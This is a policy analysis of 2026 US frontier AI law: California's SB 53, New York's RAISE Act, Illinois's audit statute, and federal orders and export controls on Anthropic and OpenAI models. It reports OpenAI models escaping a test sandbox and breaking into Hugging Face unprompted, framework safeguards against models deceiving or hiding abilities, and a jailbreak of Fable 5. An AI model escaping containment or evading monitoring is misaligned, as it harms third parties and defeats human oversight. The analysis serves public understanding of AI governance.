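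Open-source developers were mainly concerned about responsibility for altered copies of their models. The groups wanted the bill to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, but legislators did not add this. A startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer, with a duty to report incidents, only if its own training exceeds the compute threshold. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the statute does not specify whether these include copies altered by unaffiliated parties.

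Other opponents objected to any regulation by states. Technology companies and investors argued that state rules could make the United States less competitive, according to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*. OpenAI lobbied against the bill and warned Newsom in a 2025 letter that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs. Most such companies avoid these costs under SB 53, because few train models using more than 10^26 operations and fewer still earn $500 million a year. The law also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on the subject, but rules can still differ between states.

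### Why Anthropic supported it

Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. It told legislators that it would prefer a federal law, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington to agree on one. It favored SB 53's disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047.

Anthropic's main argument was that competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures as models grew more powerful. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but a legal duty would hold all of them to the same rules. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the law, since it required rivals to do things Anthropic was already doing at its own expense.

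The argument is sound for disclosure, because no large developer can now lawfully stop publishing a framework, but it is weaker for what the frameworks promise. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises in their current frameworks but allows them to promise less in later ones.

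### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

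OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked on SB 1047, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

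The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on wording the company writes itself. Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove, so companies have a reason to write vaguely. The statute helps regulators somewhat because, although it excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

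### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the law's first year, and the state concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-in had not killed or injured anyone. The statute has no general exclusion for safety evaluations, although KQED cited one as another reason for the state's conclusion. Its exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills.

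Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, went further at the same hearing, saying, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her comment supports ARI's objection about verification. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the breach, but only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day window, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. An auditor with a legal mandate would not have had to accept these terms, though the audits that legislators dropped would not have begun until 2030.

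Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, but that there was more work to do as AI advances. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

### The attorney general and calls for a stronger law

Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the breach by early September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more detail about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the inquiry as covering incidents that resulted from the operation of OpenAI and its models, alongside broader monitoring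 of the industry's compliance with California law. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, it could still have failed to follow its own framework. Hirst and Hossain wrote in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta had earlier planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

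In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. These rules would cover the period before public release, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, who warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also said that the protections might be necessary. The risk to competition would be small if the new duties applied only above the $500 million threshold, and greater if legislators extended them to all developers.

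In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still considered the law a critical first step because it generates evidence for later policy. They recommended that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Department of Technology must send legislators its first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027. The department's mandate includes which models and developers the law should cover, but not which incidents they must report.

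## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York and Illinois followed California with laws that copy most of SB 53. New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act that resembled SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing most of it with California's wording. Illinois started from that wording and added the first American requirement for independent audits of large frontier developers. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's audits start a year later.

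### Three versions of the RAISE Act

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act. In a memo on the first draft, Bores wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators removed the third-party review and whistleblower requirements before passing the bill in June 2025. The review had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Bores's office said New York's labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did.

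Hochul therefore received a bill without audits but with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York governors can sign a bill in exchange for legislators' promise to later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. In December, Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its text crossed out and SB 53 inserted almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

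After negotiating a compromise, Hochul signed the June text unchanged on December 19. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memo, which says she signed "on the basis of this agreement". Legislators finished passing the amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

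Legislators passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June, and Hochul signed it in December. A second bill from the New York State Senate (2026) amends the act by repealing that text and replacing it.

| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some models distilled from these | More than 10^26 operations |
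| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm the law targets | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Release prohibited | No prohibition |
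| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |

### What the amendment removed

The ban on release was the most important provision removed. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* said it applied when a company's own tests found an unreasonable risk, but the bill's text contains no such condition, so a company that tested carelessly and found nothing could still have broken the law.

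The ban would also have covered some models that a company never released. The June text defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model, other than to train, develop or evaluate it, so a company could not have used an unreasonably dangerous model to run its internal computer systems. Under the amended law, deploying a model means making it available to others. As in California, a large frontier developer must still address internal use in its safety framework and in its regular summaries to the state.

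The amendment also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Under the June text, these included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. The incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. The amended law uses SB 53's definition, which requires death, injury or a catastrophe in every case except certain kinds of deception by a model. The San Francisco Public Press criticized the change for turning an early warning system into a record of disasters. This is accurate for three of the four categories, but the deception category could still give an early warning.

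The amendment also weakened enforcement. It cut the maximum penalties by 90% and dropped a provision that let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop a violation. Companies no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

Some changes broadened the law. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50, and the new definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks and evasion of control separately. The amendment also dropped the requirement that a person's misuse of a model be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The June text regulated only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, but now every frontier developer must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models.

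Under the revenue test, frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less do not have to publish a safety framework, no matter how much they spend on training. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that many AI companies raise large sums from investors but have little revenue, and that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenues. The June text would have covered these companies if they spent enough on training.

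The June text also covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the computing used to produce it cost more than $5 million. But the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A newcomer that cheaply imitated a rival's model would have been exempt, so the provision mainly covered smaller models from companies that were already large.

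### The deadline, the new office and registration

Hochul's December proposal gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California's SB 53 does, but legislators restored the 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot wait until it has finished investigating to report. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies matches California's. The 72-hour deadline improves on SB 53, but it applies only to the few kinds of incident that count as critical safety incidents.

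Legislators also strengthened the wording on safety frameworks. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suggests that the different verb may not matter in practice. Requiring detail could matter more, since it gives the state a reason to reject a framework of vague promises.

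The amendment's most useful addition is an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. It can consider requiring companies to publish or report more, including what they learn after an incident. California's Department of Technology, by comparison, can only recommend changes to the definitions. Gounardes cited the office's broader authority when he told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country".

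Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must update it if ownership or other important details change. The companies share the cost of running the office, which publishes a list of those that have filed. The statute gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is unsafe, though the requirement otherwise resembles a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company covered.

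In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee and said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act gives the office power over reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably need new legislation. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act. The Department of Financial Services had opened registration, and large developers had until January 1 to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

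The amended law has no whistleblower protections of its own. It exempts universities doing academic research and, like the June text, covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState suggested that the New York limit could help the law survive a claim that it unlawfully regulates business in other states. Andreessen Horowitz had raised that objection against SB 1047.

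### Who pressed for the changes

Technology groups opposed the bill throughout. NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, lobbied against it before it passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). In June the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, called the bill "unworkable" in a letter to legislators, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying money on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The political group Leading the Future also ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress.

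Many companies asked for a law closer to SB 53, which they would have to obey anyway. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, though this does not show that the money influenced her. Sources told Transformer that Hochul's rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that the group preferred some of RAISE's wording (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards reducing "patchwork policy".

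Consistency was a good reason to use the same definitions and forms as California, but it does not explain why the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was removed. New York could have kept that ban and still let companies use the same safety framework in both states. Bores nevertheless presented the compromise as proof that SB 53 was only "a first step".

### Illinois's SB 315

In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill, SB 315, by 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and the same thresholds for training compute and revenue.

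Illinois, like New York, requires a frontier developer to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the 24-hour alert goes to a suitable authority such as the police. The penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every year and, like California, protects safety employees who report dangers.

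Companies must start filing statements and reporting incidents in 2027. Starting January 1, 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and undergo audits. The later framework deadline will make little practical difference to companies that California already requires to publish one.

### How the audits will work

Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first crosses the revenue threshold after the 2028 start date has 90 days before the duty applies. The statute does not set a deadline for completing the first audit.

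The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in AI researchers. Auditors do not need a state licence, and no official has to approve the company's choice of auditor.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, such as owning shares, and the company cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The statute does not require companies to change auditors periodically. It also does not specify whether selling the company other services, such as consulting, counts as a financial interest.

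The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act. That section covers publishing and following the safety framework, issuing reports on new models, sending summaries of internal risks to the state, and making truthful statements. The audit does not cover the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers. An auditor would check whether a company followed the incident procedures in its framework, but would not have to determine whether it met the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

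Suppose a company's framework promises that, before each new model is released, an outside team will test whether it gives help with biological weapons. If the company releases a model before the team finishes, the auditor should report a material deviation. But if the framework promises only that employees will consider the danger, a brief internal meeting might be enough to pass. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

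The auditor's report must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report describes the methods and evidence used, names the people involved, and discloses their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in the same period. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

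Failing an audit does not bring an automatic penalty, but a company that fails to follow its framework breaks the law, and the attorney general could use the auditor's findings as evidence. The findings could also be useful in California and New York, since both states penalize large developers for breaking their own frameworks and companies are likely to use much the same framework everywhere.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

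Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This objection is weak for now because startups with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to pay for an audit. Kudon answered that $500 million was not much money in a fast-growing industry. The threshold may eventually cover many more companies than legislators intended, but a company earning that much can afford lawyers.

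Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because an auditor could leak details of a company's technology or security weaknesses. Illinois lets the company require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept limits on taking notes or copying documents. These restrictions could make it harder to document a violation. But the auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, so a company would have trouble justifying limits that made a proper audit impossible.

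Few organizations are ready to perform the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warned that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Legislators postponed the start date from 2027 to 2028, which gives both groups time to prepare. The same amendments addressed an objection by the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, that the bill would let a next-door neighbor serve as auditor.

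TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This objection would be strong if auditors had to certify that a model was safe, but it is weaker when they only have to compare a company's conduct with its written promises. Even that can require judgment. In the dispute over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics read the same framework differently. An auditor would at least see internal records that the critics did not have.

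The main argument for audits is that employees have reasons to avoid findings that would delay a profitable product. Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, compares AI developers with Boeing, whose employees took over part of certifying its aircraft. Commercial pressure contributed to poor scrutiny of the 737 MAX's flawed control system, and 346 people died in two crashes. Schwab also cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services. That example supports strict independence rules more than audits in general, since Enron had an outside auditor.

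Schwab wants an independent body to accredit assessors, and wants regulators to have access to their findings. The assessors would check compliance, repeat the company's tests of what its model can do, try to defeat the model's safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. Illinois requires only the compliance check, whereas the EU's code generally requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself.

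Auditing companies only against their own frameworks can also encourage them to promise less. A company with a demanding framework is more likely to fail an audit than one with a lax framework, even if its models are safer. Illinois's audits can show the public whether companies keep their promises, but the state would need to set minimum standards to stop companies from weakening their frameworks.

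### OpenAI, Anthropic and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, SB 315. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, partly because it did not want different rules in each state. It supported SB 315 as part of a common standard for the most capable models and the worst harms, which would leave smaller companies free to grow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". Several large states adopt nearly identical laws without waiting for Congress to set a national rule, and companies then follow those laws nationwide.

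The similarity of the three laws addresses OpenAI's earlier complaint about conflicting rules, but not its argument that federal agencies have the expertise to handle weapons risks. It also makes compliance cheaper for OpenAI than it would be under three different laws.

The amendments to SB 315 clarified who could perform audits and how companies could protect confidential information. Anthropic asked for them, as did the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports regulation. Anthropic had supported SB 53 because competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work. That argument is stronger when a law requires audits, because a shared legal duty does little to restrain a competitor if nobody checks whether it complies.

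Kudon objected that the audit requirement broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework. The requirement adds work but does not conflict with the California or New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three laws had effectively become a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and nationwide. If so, Illinois's audit requirement for the largest developers applies in practice to the whole country.

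Illinois also tried to keep weaker federal rules from replacing its audit requirement. A company can comply with the state law by following federal rules that the emergency management agency has designated as equivalent, but those rules must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

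Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also introduced frontier AI bills. If more states copy the existing laws, they will strengthen OpenAI's national standard but might also entrench its weaknesses. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called SB 315 a positive development but warned that states could lock in "relatively modest baseline accountability standards".

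## The Trump administration's 2026 orders, export controls and company accord

President Trump returned to office opposed to regulating AI. He revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. But by the end of June 2026, an order from his administration had led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, and OpenAI had held back a new model at the government's request. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so officials relied on export controls, informal requests and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

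### Mythos and the postponed order

In April 2026, Anthropic shared a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software flaws to distribute more widely. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic limited access voluntarily. No federal rule required it to, or would have required another company with such a model to do the same.

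Trump was due to sign an executive order drafted by the White House on May 21, but he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares that draft with the version Trump signed privately on June 2. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other outsiders received it. The signed order allows 30, though some industry officials wanted 14. The only other notable change BGR found was a larger consulting role for the secretary of commerce. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order without changing much else in it.

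Biden's order, which Trump revoked 17 months before signing his own, required companies to report their own test results but did not give officials access to the models. Trump's order invites companies to give officials the models themselves, but they can decline. The two orders differ more than PPC Land, a trade news site, suggested when it described the signing as a return to Biden's policy.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

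Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to prioritize defending government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned the choice of the Treasury, since much of the government's technical cybersecurity expertise is in other departments.

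Section 3 deals with new models. Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles much of US electronic spying and code-breaking, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

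The order sets no compute threshold. Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to find dangerous models, but it gives companies less warning than a compute threshold would, especially because the capability threshold is classified and officials may choose not to share it. Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considered defining a covered frontier model the order's most consequential and most difficult task. Tech Policy Press published a proposal to keep the benchmarks secret but add a public test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

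Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

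The 30 days therefore run before a release to selected partners, and the public release could come later still. The order sets no standard that the model must meet in that time.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement because the order does not invoke any statute that would allow it. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, so it does not limit officials' other powers, such as export controls.

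Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this left unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse.

### Hacking ability, but not loss of control

Biden's order could cover a model because of dangers involving weapons, cyberattacks or the evasion of human control, but Trump's order covers only cyberattacks. Under Trump's order, a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also very capable at hacking.

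The benchmark is still somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model needs hacking skill, among other things, to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. But the order does not direct officials to test whether a model deceives its developer or tries to avoid monitoring, and it does not require companies to report an escape. The review period would also have started too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing.

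Section 4 has a similar limit. It is aimed at "anyone who utilizes AI" to gain illegal access to a computer, so it fits poorly when a model breaks in without being asked and nobody at the company wanted it to.

The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that does mention control, directing defense and intelligence agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This directive applies to the government's own use of AI and places no duty on a company testing a model in its own datacenter.

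### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was based on the same technology as Mythos, but its safeguards passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, was available only to a smaller group of approved users.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable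 way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some accounts therefore describe a ban on foreigners and others a withdrawal of the models.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Bars all foreign nationals | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Allows release of Mythos 5 to trusted partners | Still off | Cleared for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
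| June 30 | Lifts the controls on both | Still off | Cleared partners only |
| July 1 | None | Back worldwide | Back for approved users |

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The White House was reportedly worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5.

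Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that the jailbreak was serious. The company said the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. No tester had found one, but the company conceded that someone probably would eventually. Its safeguards aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it monitored use to stop attacks that succeeded.

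Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot determine who was right about it. Either way, a ban on foreign users was a poor remedy for the danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and if Anthropic had been able to tell users' nationalities apart, every American would have kept access under the order. The ban makes more sense as a response to fears about China.

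It also reflects the power officials had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips to particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter that ended the restrictions stated that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, which supports this reading. The letter also covered "deemed" exports, which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

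It is doubtful that a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction covers a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the question was never tested. Just Security added that without broader AI safety rules, the department might have no tool except one-off private orders like this one.

To end the dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to future models for testing and assigned research teams to work on the government's concerns. It would also develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had earlier asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If so, the administration used legal force only after its request failed.

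Some critics suspected that the June order was part of a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the order looked more like a continuation of that feud than an attempt to regulate frontier models. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later weakens this theory but does not rule it out.

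### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the change, which he called "bad news". According to a second analysis by RANE (2026), OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" but saw it as the best way to reach a wider release.

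Until the GPT-5.6 decision, it was unclear whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or starting a policy for the whole industry. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from that decision that the policy was industry-wide. Some technology executives had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, but PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that parts of the industry now longed for the kind of regulation Biden had favored. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

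### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, though no law requires a license. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument most fully. Officials decide which models need review, who may use them early and when the public may have them. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But once the government had used export controls against Anthropic, every other developer had to assume that the government's requests carried the same threat.

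People with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeated its author's earlier prediction that the June order would turn into involuntary preapproval, and treated the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions as confirmation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had raised a milder concern, asking whether officials would use the review period to extract concessions.

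The administration describes its policy as voluntary cooperation, and the text of the June order supports that description. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. The directive to Anthropic relied on a separate, older power, and officials lifted it within three weeks. No published account from the summer shows the government permanently blocking a release.

Conner's description of what happened in June is the better one. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to offer its models to foreigners, and the government used that word in its letter. OpenAI faced only a request, but it made its decision while its main rival's best models were offline. It is harder to say whether June was the start of a lasting system, because that depends on the voluntary framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026),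 an October article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, lists what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

The secrecy of the arrangement matters more than what it is called. An ordinary licensing law sets a standard, a deadline and a way to appeal, and a company that fails can find out what to fix. None of these is public here. Conner warned that a president could approve a model from a company in which his family had invested and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, without anyone knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present arrangement would make it hard to detect. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticized case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

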